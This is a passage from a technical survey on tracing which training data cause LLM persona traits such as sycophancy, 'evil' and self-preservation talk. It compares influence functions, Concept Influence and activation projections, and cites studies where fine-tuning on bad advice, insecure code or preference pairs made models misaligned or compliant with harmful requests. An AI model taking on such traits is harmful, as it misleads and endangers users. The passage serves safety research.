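Kowal and colleagues' formula for Concept Influence omits the minus sign that appears in their standard influence formula. If the document gradient is the gradient of the loss, as in their later derivation, a positive score marks a document that *lowers* the activation. The formula above doesn't have this problem because g(d) already contains the minus sign.

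The formula also assumes that v keeps its meaning as the parameters change. Lu and colleagues report one result that supports this. They ran a fine-tuned Gemma model's responses through its base model and compared the three main directions along which each model's activations varied between personas. The cosine similarities were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, so fine-tuning largely preserved these directions in this model. A direction for one narrow trait might be less stable.

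### The choice of prompts still matters

A direction may look like a way to avoid choosing prompts, but each text still affects the scores through its Jacobian. A single linear layer shows how. Suppose the layer turns an input vector e into the activation a = We, where W holds its parameters. Write δ(d) for the change in activation that would make document d more probable fastest. With the Hessian set to the identity, the influence score is

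I_v(d) = (v · δ(d)) × (e(x) · e(d))

The factor v · δ(d) measures how strongly the document pushes the activation along the trait direction. The factor e(x) · e(d) measures how similar the document's input is to the text in the query. The next table applies both factors to two documents from the toy example, with invented numbers and two query texts, one about a shutdown and one about ageing.

| Document | Push along v | Similarity to shutdown text | Score | Similarity to ageing text | Score |
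|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story of the pleading AI | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Essay on clinging to life | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The order reverses even though the direction is the same in both cases. Real models have many layers and aren't linear, so the score doesn't split this neatly, but similarity between the texts still affects it. The researcher should therefore average the query gradient over varied texts, as with log-probabilities.

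Kowal and colleagues sampled responses from the fine-tuned model, ranked them with a judge, and averaged the gradients over the few responses that showed the trait most strongly. Their query therefore depends on chosen examples both for the direction and for the texts whose gradients they averaged.

### Later layers drop out

The activation at layer ℓ depends only on parameters up to that layer, so the query gradient is zero for all later layers. Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, a document's effect on those later layers adds nothing to its score. Kowal and colleagues took their directions from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. They therefore ignored more than a quarter of Qwen's layers and about half of Llama's. In most experiments they also used only the attention parameters, which worked about as well and needed much less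 memory.

Leaving out the later layers may reduce matches on wording, since those layers produced such matches in Grosse and colleagues' "survive and thrive" query. But later layers also help turn internal states into words. If fine-tuning mostly taught a model to express a trait it already represented internally, much of the change could lie in those layers, and leaving them out would give the responsible documents low scores.

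### A higher activation is not the same as more of the trait

In a Concept Influence query, the response is part of the text the model reads, so the query doesn't include the response's probability. For example, training on either an essay about how to spot flattery or a transcript of an assistant flattering a user could raise the activation along the sycophancy direction when the model reads a flattering reply, but only the transcript is likely to make the model write such a reply.

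The steering results make it plausible that activation along v is linked to behaviour, but steering adds a large multiple of v while the model is writing. A training document changes the activation only slightly, on particular texts, and may also alter later layers so that they cancel this change. The activation along v can also rise just because all the activations get larger. If a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), doubling a raises the activation along v from 3 to 6 without changing the angle between them. Dividing by the length of a removes this effect.

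A direct way to deal with the problem is to also score the same documents with a contrastive query. Documents that rank highly for both queries are better candidates for sources of the trait. Those that rank highly only for the trait direction may help the model recognise the trait without making the model more likely to show it.

### The toy example with a direction

Suppose the researcher builds a direction for self-preservation and averages the query gradient over texts on many subjects. The averaging shrinks the topic part to zero. But the responses with the trait happened to use a chat layout more than those without it, so the direction also partly represents format. The query gradient is (1, 0, 0.4), where the numbers are the trait, topic and format parts.

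| Document | From trait | From topic | From format | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, essay on clinging to life | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| D, generic chat | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| A, story of the pleading AI | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| B, shutdown manual | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The essay ranks first and the manual last, as they should. But the generic chat scores higher than the story of the pleading AI, even though the chat has no trait part. If the format part of the query were above 0.5, the chat would rank first.

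To correct this, the researcher can build a format direction from trait-free responses in two layouts and subtract the part of v that lies along it. If this works perfectly, the query gradient becomes (1, 0, 0), and the scores are 3 for the essay, 2 for the story and 0 for the other two. If the trait and format directions overlap, the subtraction will also remove some of the trait.

### Can one direction stand for a persona?

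A persona's direction may contain something that many personas share, in addition to its several traits. Lu and colleagues looked for shared structure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per character. They averaged the activations for each character, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Then they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most.

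Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in the activations, but well above one. On 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the total variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A direction built from a few responses could easily pick up some content and syntax too.

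The largest component was similar in all three models, with ghosts, bards and other fanciful characters at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' default persona was near the consultants' end, within 3% of the full range. The team repeated the analysis with the 240 traits and again found a space with few dimensions, whose main component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

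A direction for "flippant" may therefore partly measure distance from the default assistant. Documents that make a model less like an assistant, perhaps fiction or forum arguments, could then rank highly for many unrelated traits. One remedy is to subtract the part of the trait direction that lies along the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues define this axis as the mean activation of the default persona minus the mean over fully role-played characters. If the cosine between the two directions is −0.6, the subtraction leaves a vector 0.8 times as long as the original. Another remedy is to rank documents for several traits and look for those that rank highly for all of them.

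Distance from the assistant is also a poor measure of a persona's character. In Qwen, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful responses. Across prompts, a response's position on the axis correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses on the next turn, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation.

Adding several trait directions together doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is just another single direction. Consider three invented documents scored for the two traits of the contemptuous expert:

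| Document | Contempt | Overconfidence | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of insults | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Bad financial forecasts | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Columns by a scornful critic | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A query made by summing the contempt and overconfidence directions can't distinguish a document that raises both traits from one that raises only one of them. To tell them apart, the researcher can score each document on the two traits separately and rank by the lower score. The researcher should also keep the separate ranking for each trait, because documents with only insults and documents with only overconfident forecasts could still produce the persona together.

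In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested whether several persona directions work better than raw activations for detecting a trait. For sycophancy, they instructed Llama 3.2 3B to play five sycophantic characters (including a flatterer and an enabler), five opposites (such as a sceptic) and its default persona. For deception, they used eight deceptive characters, seven honest ones and the default. They averaged the activations at layer 14 for each character and extracted the main components.

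They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using five datasets for each behaviour. One set of probes received the model's full activations of 3,072 numbers each, and the other received only their positions along the first three persona components. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, so a probe on the full activations had many more weights than examples and could easily learn quirks of its dataset.

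The three-component probes did better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of different training and test datasets. They sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, where the dataset's quirks help a probe classify examples. For sycophancy, the datasets formed two clusters. Probes on the full activations transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and using the persona components improved transfer between the clusters.

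This supports building directions from many characters and questions instead of one labelled dataset. The two clusters also fit the earlier evidence that sycophancy is more than one behaviour, although Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are an artefact of the method. The evidence is limited because the sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples and both models were small Llama models. The experiment also tested detection, and a direction that detects a trait well may still be poor at finding the training documents that caused it.

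More directions may not be enough if a trait isn't linear. Lu and colleagues think the assistant persona probably doesn't correspond exactly to one direction, and suggest that some of it may be stored in the parameters without appearing clearly in the activations. A query built from activations would miss that part.

### Using one part of the network as the query

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) makes the query still more specific by measuring what one component of the network does. Most of its experiments concern attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One kind, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more probable.

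The method has three stages. The researcher finds a component with the behaviour of interest, writes a function f that measures this behaviour, and computes influence scores using only the component's own parameters, u:

I_u(d) = ∇_u f(θ)ᵀ H_u⁻¹ g_u(d)

For an induction head, f measures how much the head adds to the logits of the correct next tokens in repeated blocks of random tokens. Random tokens have no topic, so the query can't match documents by topic. A trait query can't avoid topics this way, because traits such as flattery only appear in meaningful text.

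Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Removing high-influence samples, which made up at most about 10% of the training samples, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating such samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or code, and some were meaningless strings. Few people reading these samples would have picked them as important.

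The samples chosen for one induction head also scored high for other induction heads, but about ten times lower for most heads of other kinds. One head was therefore a reasonable stand-in for the general ability to continue patterns. But the samples mainly affected how quickly that ability developed. Models trained with the samples removed or duplicated eventually reached similar scores, and the heads continued to strengthen even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during the key period. The top-ranked documents for a trait that develops in pretraining might likewise speed up its development without being necessary for it.

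Chen and colleagues suggest applying the method to SAE features, using the feature's activation as f and the SAE's own weights as u. Their only evidence so far is example documents. It is also unclear what such a score estimates, because the SAE is a separate network and training the language model never changed the SAE's weights. For a trait, it makes more sense to take the feature's direction and compute the gradient through the language model, as in Concept Influence.

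Restricting the gradient to one component also misses documents that act through earlier parts of the network. An induction head relies on other heads that attend to the previous token, so a document could strengthen it by improving those heads, and the restricted gradient would miss that effect. Concept Influence can count such effects because its query gradient covers the layers up to the chosen one. This matters more for sycophancy or self-preservation talk, which probably depend on many components at once.

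## Scoring documents by projection instead of by gradient

Concept Influence still requires a gradient for every document. A trait direction also allows a score that takes much less compute, because it needs only the model's activations on the document. The researcher averages these activations and measures how far the average lies along the direction. Kowal and colleagues derive two such projection scores, projection difference and the vector filter, from the Concept Influence formula. The derivation starts with ordinary approximations and ends with substitutions that are plausible but not mathematically guaranteed.

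### From Concept Influence to a projection

As before, δ(d) is the change in activation that would make document d more probable fastest, so δ(d) = −∇_a L(d). By the chain rule, the document gradient is J_ℓ(d)ᵀ δ(d) for the parameters up to layer ℓ, which are the only ones that count here. Concept Influence is then

I_v(d) = vᵀ J_ℓ(x) H⁻¹ J_ℓ(d)ᵀ δ(d)

Four changes turn this into a projection:

| Change | Resulting score | What it drops |
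|---|---|---|
| Set the Hessian H to the identity | vᵀ M δ(d), where M = J_ℓ(x) J_ℓ(d)ᵀ | How sharply the loss curves in each direction |
| Set M to the identity | v · δ(d) | How similar the document is to the query text |
| Replace δ(d) with a difference in activations | v · [ā(x_d, y_d) − ā(x_d, y′_d)] | The loss and its gradient |
| Omit the model's own response | v · ā(x_d, y_d) | What the model would have written anyway |

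Here x_d and y_d are the prompt and response in document d, y′_d is the model's own response to the same prompt, and ā is the average activation at layer ℓ over the response tokens. The third row is projection difference, which Anthropic's persona-vector work introduced, and the fourth is the vector filter.

The matrix M links the query text to the document. In the single linear layer described earlier, M is the identity matrix multiplied by the similarity e(x) · e(d), so setting M to the identity treats every document as equally similar to the query text. In that example, the story of the pleading AI then scores 2 and the essay on clinging to life scores 3, whether the query text is about a shutdown or about ageing. The ranking no longer depends on how the query text is worded, but it also doesn't account for whether what the model learns from a document would carry over to the prompts the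 researcher cares about.

The replacement for δ(d) is a heuristic. While δ(d) measures how the activations would have to move for the later layers to predict the training response, the replacement measures how differently the model represents two finished texts. Kowal and colleagues link the two with an informal argument that a large loss gradient goes with a large gap between the training response and the model's own. If the training responses are sampled from the model itself, both quantities average to zero, so they agree. In other cases they can differ, as they might for the earlier essay on how to spot flattery.

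Omitting the model's own response is also a heuristic. Kowal and colleagues warn that the vector filter may give high scores to text the model already tends to produce.

The published derivation makes two sign errors that cancel, so both final formulas have the right sign. It gives the score in the second row as v · ∇_a L(d), without a minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the documents that most lower the activation along v. The next step treats the loss gradient as pointing towards the training response, when it points away from it. Anyone who uses v · ∇_a L(d) itself as the score has to reverse its sign.

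### When the model would have written the document anyway

To see why the model's own response matters, suppose activations have two components, flattery and formality, and the sycophancy direction is v = (1, 0).

| Training response | Its activation | Activation of the model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavish praise for a user's poem | (6, 2) | (5.9, 2) | 6 | 0.1 |
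| Tax advice that opens with a compliment | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| Blunt criticism of a business plan | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | 2 | −3 |
| Train times in very formal prose | (1, 6) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |

The vector filter ranks the praise for the poem first, but training on it would change little because the model already praises poems this lavishly. The praise's projection difference is therefore close to zero. The criticism of the business plan has a positive vector filter score even though it would teach the model to flatter less, so a vector filter score of zero doesn't separate responses that increase flattery from those that reduce it.

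Subtracting the same number from every score leaves a ranking unchanged. The two methods therefore rank documents identically when the model's own responses lie equally far along v for every prompt, as one might roughly expect for a dataset of only arithmetic exercises. Their rankings differ most when only some prompts invite the trait. Relatedly, Kowal and colleagues suggest that projection difference did best for sycophancy on two of their datasets because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning.

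The model's own responses should come from the checkpoint before the training under study. A model that has already learned from a document may reproduce its style, and the projection difference would then be near zero for the documents that had the most effect. Projection scores therefore estimate what a dataset would do to a model that hasn't yet trained on it, whereas Concept Influence starts from the finished model.

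Projection difference is also noisy if the researcher samples only one response per prompt. Suppose the model's responses to the tax question vary along v with a standard deviation of 2. A difference of 3 is then only 1.5 standard deviations. Averaging four responses would halve the noise.

### What the scores cost

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples from a dataset of misaligned opinions. The last column extends their timings to a million examples, assuming the time per example stays the same.

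| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 13.5 days |

An ordinary influence query took 1,161 seconds, so using a direction as the query saves no time by itself. The time saved comes from avoiding parameter gradients. The timings for the two gradient methods exclude approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because the model has to generate a response to every prompt, one token at a time.

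The averaged activations are small enough to store. If the researcher keeps them for the layers of interest, scoring another trait takes only one dot product per document.

A researcher can use both kinds of score by running the vector filter on the whole dataset and computing gradients only for the highest-scoring few per cent. The gradient step should also include a random sample of the remaining documents, because the filter could miss documents that affect a trait without resembling it, like the indirect evidence that Dai and colleagues found for grammar.

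### Preference pairs

For a preference pair, applying projection difference to each response and subtracting gives

[ā(x_d, y_d⁺) − ā(x_d, y′_d)] − [ā(x_d, y_d⁻) − ā(x_d, y′_d)] = ā(x_d, y_d⁺) − ā(x_d, y_d⁻)

where y_d⁺ is the chosen response and y_d⁻ the rejected one. The model's own response cancels, so nobody has to generate it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, call this difference the datapoint vector, u_d, and score each pair by its cosine with a direction v:

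score(d) = (v · u_d) / (‖v‖ ‖u_d‖)

They used the method to study OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. After DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, it had refused such requests with or without the extra instruction.

To build the direction, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 generated prompts. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt with and without the extra instruction, from the checkpoints before and after DPO. They kept the 150 prompts that produced harmful responses only from the later checkpoint and only with the instruction. For each of these, they used the earlier checkpoint to compute activations for a harmful and a harmless response, and subtracted the harmless activations from the harmful ones. They then averaged the 150 differences.

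This selection seems to have made the direction specific to prompts with the extra instruction. Adding the direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on those prompts, but had little effect on the same kind of request without the instruction. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

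Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 128 hours for a version of LESS adapted to DPO. These figures exclude building the direction, which appears to have required about 3.2 million responses, based on the sampling procedure. The gradient method also benefited from that work because it used the same 150 prompts.

The cosine can be misleading when the two responses are almost identical. With v = (1, 0), a pair with u_d = (0.1, 0) has a cosine of 1, while a pair with u_d = (3, 4) has a cosine of only 0.6, even though its projection is 30 times as large. A difference as small as 0.1 could easily be noise. Looking at the projection as well as the cosine makes such pairs easy to spot.

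Because the scores take little compute, Xiao and Aranguri could also search without choosing a behaviour in advance. They took about 350 ordinary user prompts, calculated how the response to each changed during DPO, and compared each change with a random sample of preference pairs. Grouping similar rows and columns of the resulting table revealed several changes, including more bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. A person still had to read the groups to interpret them. A researcher with no trait in mind can use this method to find candidates for a query.

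### Predicting which values a dataset will change

A ranking always has a top document, even if the dataset as a whole discourages the trait. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) gives an example from Olmo 3 7B, which became more willing to validate a user's psychosis after DPO. The highest-scoring preference pair favoured compliance, as expected, but the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal. We can't tell from the ranking alone why the model learned from the first pair and not the second.

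The study therefore asked whether projections can predict the overall effect of a dataset. It covered 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. For each value k, example responses that favoured or opposed it gave a vector v_k. The predicted change is the average projection over the dataset's n documents:

(1/n) Σ_d v_k · u_d

For preference data, u_d was the chosen response's activation minus the rejected one's. For supervised fine-tuning, it was the training response's activation minus the activation of the model's own response. The study also tried activation gradients and text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers without using the model under study. To measure the real changes, the study ran 43,960 queries before and after training, each setting two values against each other, and ranked the values by how often they won.

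The predicted and actual changes were positively correlated for most models and methods. Activations gave the most consistent results and worked better for DPO, while text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. For a narrow dataset of buggy code, activations gave a moderate correlation but embeddings failed, probably because the prompts looked like ordinary programming questions. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which makes sense because an average needs far fewer documents than a ranking. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), a shorter paper, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 for Olmo's value changes during DPO.

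These correlations compare values with one another because a positive projection means little alone. Value vectors share a large component, and many datasets may align with it. Suppose three value vectors each have 3 units along a shared direction and 1 unit along a direction of their own. If a dataset's average update has 2 units along the shared direction and 0.5, 0 and −0.5 along the three separate ones, the projections are 6.5, 6 and 5.5. All three are positive, even though the update is negative along the direction that distinguishes the third value from the others.

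As with the Assistant Axis, a shared component can make the same documents rank highest for many different traits. Subtracting the average of many value vectors would remove this component, but it would also discard a real effect if the dataset changed what the values have in common.

In this study, much of what the values had in common was refusal. For some values, the example responses that most strongly favoured the value were refusals, such as declining a request out of respect for intellectual property. A method that detected only whether a dataset teaches refusal could therefore appear to predict dozens of values at once. The study included a second set of queries and example responses without refusals, but the value changes were still somewhat correlated with refusal. The projections sometimes but not always predicted more than refusal could explain.

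*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive". One failure shows a weakness in the formula for preference pairs. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the projections predicted a safer model. But the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself, and the model became less safe. The formula doesn't capture this difference because the model's own response cancels out, even though it still matters in training.

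Projections also poorly predicted the size of a change. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a set of about 16,000 pairs reverses the direction of every predicted change but not its size. But training on the swapped set, which favoured refusal, changed the model more, and more predictably, than training on the original, possibly because it is easier to reinforce a model's existing habits than to reverse them.

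Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested a related idea more broadly. They trained four base models on one value at a time, for 49 values, and measured how each run changed the model's behaviour on 66 values. They then checked whether values with similar vectors rose and fell together. The best activation-based vectors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, compared with 0.05 for embeddings of the values' written descriptions. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded 0.89. Directions in activation space therefore help predict what training on a trait will do, but they leave much of it unexplained.

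### Pretraining documents

Projection difference can't be computed for a web page, because the page contains no prompt or assistant response. The researcher can apply the vector filter to the whole page, but the scores will also reflect the page's genre. One possible substitute for projection difference is to compare each page with others on the same topic. Another is to cut the page in half, let the model continue the first half, and subtract the activations of that continuation from those of the real second half. Both methods would need testing.

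In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the vector filter to a million web pages, using SAE features in place of a trait direction. To find relevant features, they fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on bad advice and, separately, on good advice from the same field, then looked for features that were more active after the bad advice. They then steered the models with these features to test which could cause misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned responses 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

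They scored every page by the average activation of each of 23 such features over all its tokens. An average suits this purpose better than a maximum, because one striking word can't put a page at the top. The pages came in equal numbers from 24 topics, and three kinds of content recurred among the highest-scoring ones:

- Descriptions of villains, often from fan sites about fictional characters.
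- Texts about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse.
- Sarcastic or mocking writing on many different subjects, much of it from blogs and opinion pieces.

Like the essay on how to spot flattery, the accounts of abuse may activate a feature without teaching a model the behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retrieved pages. Training on a feature's top 1,000 pages, each presented as the response to a generic prompt, made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. The effect on behaviour was much weaker. For three of the features, they used a language model to clean up selected pages and write a matching prompt for each. Training on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned responses, and 32% of the responses at that setting were incoherent.

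The results changed when a language model wrote new prompt-response pairs, using the same pages only as inspiration. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses after training on 1,000 of these pairs at the highest learning rate.

| Model | Pairs based on high-scoring pages | Pairs based on random pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.3 | 3.8 |

Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned response were about 2.3 times as high with the high-scoring pages. The pages' content therefore mattered, but its effect was clear only after a language model had rewritten it as a conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the conversational format from that of the rewriting model's phrasing.

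None of these tests shows that the pages created the features. The developers haven't published the four models' pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a public collection of similar web text, and the pages they found may not have been in any model's training set. Even if they were, fine-tuning a finished model on a page is different from removing that page before pretraining. A direct test would require pretraining models with and without such pages and checking whether the features still develop, which was beyond the team's computing budget.

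Scanning a full pretraining corpus would also take a lot of compute, even without gradients. Scanning the million pages took up to eight days with the largest model. At that rate, a billion pages would take about 22 years on the same hardware, so a researcher would need many more processors, a smaller model or a sample of the corpus.

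## How the choice of query changes which documents rank as sources

A researcher can score the same documents for the same trait with a single completion, an average over prompts, a contrast or a trait direction, and can score a direction with or without parameter gradients. The rankings often differ. Before trusting one, the researcher needs to know how much they differ and whether the query or the scoring method caused the difference.

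### Measuring how far two rankings differ

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. Number the n documents from 1 for the highest score to n for the lowest, and let dᵢ be the difference between document i's two positions. If no documents tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The next table shows where the four toy documents rank under four of the toy queries. The direction used in the table is the one that still contains some format.

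| Document | Single completion | Average of five completions | Average of five contrasts | Trait direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, story of the pleading AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B, shutdown manual | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C, essay on clinging to life | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D, generic chat | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The single completion and the trait direction put the documents in exactly opposite orders, so their correlation is −1. The trait direction has a correlation of 0.4 with both the average and the contrast. The other three pairs of queries each have a correlation of −0.4.

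Every score used to compute this table is correct for its own query. Two queries may measure different things, so a negative correlation between their rankings doesn't show that either ranking is faulty.

Rank correlation gives every position the same weight, but most people who use attribution read only the top of the list. Suppose two rankings of 10,000 documents are identical except that the documents in places 1–100 have swapped with those in places 101–200. The correlation is 0.99999, yet the two top-100 lists have no document in common. Top-k overlap reveals the difference:

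overlap = (number of documents in both top-k lists) / k

If two rankings of n documents are unrelated, their top k documents have an expected overlap of k/n, so a 20% overlap between two top fifths is no better than chance. Overlap can also be high when the rankings disagree below the top k. If two rankings of 10,000 documents have the same top 100 and the rest are in random order, the overlap in the top 100 is 100%, but the correlation is only about 0.03. It makes sense to report both correlation and overlap, with overlap measured at several values of k. Someone who plans to keep the lowest-ranked documents should measure overlap at the bottom too.

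Some disagreement is just noise. The correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 that Paulo and colleagues found between training runs of one model give a benchmark. Scores from different models fell well below it, mostly at 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice. A standard correction for noise divides the correlation between rankings A and B by the geometric mean of each one's correlation with its own rerun:

ρ_corrected = ρ_AB / √(ρ_AA ρ_BB)

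If the rankings from two methods correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.8 with its own rerun, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.5. Noise would then explain only a small part of the disagreement. This correction assumes that the noise in the two rankings is independent.

These numbers don't show which kinds of documents two rankings place differently. To find out, the researcher has to look at what the top documents in each ranking have in common, such as a label, a topic or a source. Labels are convenient but can mislead. For example, WildGuard recognised bad advice better than EK-FAC did, but was slightly worse at choosing which examples to remove.

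### Separating the query from the scoring method

Published comparisons often change the query and the scoring method together. The following table separates them.

| Query | Scored with parameter gradients | Scored with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | Influence functions, LESS | Similarity between a document's activations and a completion's |
| Trait direction | Concept Influence | Vector filter, projection difference |

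Each row of the table uses a different query, and each column uses a different scoring method. LESS and the vector filter differ in both, so comparing them can't show whether the query or the scoring method changed the ranking.

Even methods in the same row or column differ in other ways. Concept Influence leaves out the later layers, and projection scores use the model from before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of the two checkpoints to future work. Their experiments still come closest to separating the effect of the query from that of the scoring method, because they tested influence functions, Concept Influence and both projection scores on the same data.

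### Four half-benign training sets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, one at a time, and studied the traits "evil" and sycophancy. Half of each dataset was benign and the other half was flawed in one particular way:

| Dataset | Benign example | Flawed example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Opinions | Stays neutral on Germany's influence in the EU | Cites invented leaked documents about a German plot |
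| Bad Medical Advice | Warns a diabetic user never to skip insulin | Recommends skipping every third dose |
| Insecure Code | Passes user input to a database safely | Lets an attacker insert database commands |
| GSM8K Mistakes | Solves a school maths problem | Makes an error and gives the wrong answer |

The researchers trained a model on a mixed dataset for one epoch, then built both gradient queries from either the one or the five of its responses that a judge ranked highest for the trait. The influence function used the loss on these responses, and Concept Influence used their activation along a persona vector. The two projection scores used the same vector.

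The researchers then removed increasing shares of the data from the top or bottom of each ranking, retrained the model and measured the trait again. A good ranking should lower the trait when its top examples are missing and raise it when its bottom examples are missing. The results differed somewhat by model and trait:

| Model and trait | Main result |
|---|---|
| Qwen, "evil" | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection scores beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice. |
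| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept Influence and projection difference beat influence functions on all four. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
| Llama, "evil" | Methods that used the direction beat influence functions. Insecure code didn't misalign the model. |
| Llama, sycophancy | Methods that used the direction beat influence functions. The vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice. |

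The paper's abstract says that Concept Influence and its approximations perform comparably to influence functions, but the body says that Concept Influence outperforms influence functions across all datasets and traits. The figures support the body's claim for Concept Influence on the planted data. "Comparable" is a fair description of the projection scores, which did better than influence functions in some settings and worse in others, and of the later test on real conversations, where Concept Influence had no consistent lead.

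Training on a small part of the data could produce a much stronger trait than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues found that Qwen's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full Insecure Code dataset, but around 10 after training on only the most influential examples. Part of this increase probably came from removing the benign half of the dataset. Training on less data may also have contributed, since Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad advice misaligned a model slightly more than the full dataset did. A random subset of only the flawed code would be a better comparison than the full mixture.

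### How similar the rankings were

Kowal and colleagues compared scores from influence functions and Concept Influence on four datasets. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. Both methods used the same responses and the same kind of Hessian approximation, so changing the query from the probability of a response to the activation along a direction was enough to change much of the ranking.

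Noise is unlikely to be the main cause. If each method had a rerun correlation of 0.8, correcting for noise would raise the correlation between them to only about 0.46 to 0.56. The two methods also scored the same fine-tuned model, so differences between training runs can't explain the gap.

Scoring documents with only every fifth or sixth layer, a shortcut, usually had a smaller effect than changing the query. In most settings, the resulting scores correlated above 0.9 with the scores from all layers. The correlations dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 on medical advice and maths, so skipping layers can sometimes change a ranking almost as much as a new query does.

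The three methods that used the persona vector nearly always correlated more strongly with one another than the projection scores did with influence functions. A shared direction seems to make rankings similar even when only one of the methods uses gradients. Kowal and colleagues also conclude that gradients and activations capture different kinds of influence. Both conclusions can be true, because Concept Influence uses the same direction as the projection scores but also uses gradients, as influence functions do.

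### The revenge prompt

One example shows what the two gradient methods disagreed about. Kowal and colleagues asked a Qwen model fine-tuned on Misaligned Opinions how it would take revenge on someone who had hurt it. The response recommended buying a weapon and using it, but also contained remarks about identity verification, customer statistics, privacy and freedom of speech laws.

The researchers grouped the training examples by the SAE features active on them and added up the influence in each group. When the query was the response's probability, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When the query was the "evil" direction, the top groups concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and criticism of society. Nearly all the influence in these groups came from the flawed half of the data.

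The legal and tax groups may be correct results. The query included a sentence about identity checks and speech laws, and training on legal text could well make that sentence more probable. These groups are useless only for finding the sources of the violence.

The top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for the influence function. This ratio has little meaning, because Concept Influence measures a change in activation and the influence function measures a change in loss. Doubling the length of the direction would double every Concept Influence score without changing how the documents rank.

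The names of the groups found with the direction also sound closer to "evil", but that doesn't prove that these groups caused the trait. The flawed opinions were often about politics, religion and conspiracies, so their topics could have produced the same list. Kowal and colleagues therefore removed whole groups and retrained the model. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the trait more than removing those chosen by the influence function. The gap was largest when 25–80% of the examples were removed. This is better evidence than the group names, but it covers only one model, dataset and trait.

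### When changing the examples makes little difference

The retrained models behaved similarly whether the query used one response or five. But the test was easy for single responses, so this result may not weaken the case against them. A judge had picked the response that showed the trait most strongly, and half of the training data was clearly flawed. A ranking could do well by separating the two halves, even if its order within each half was poor.

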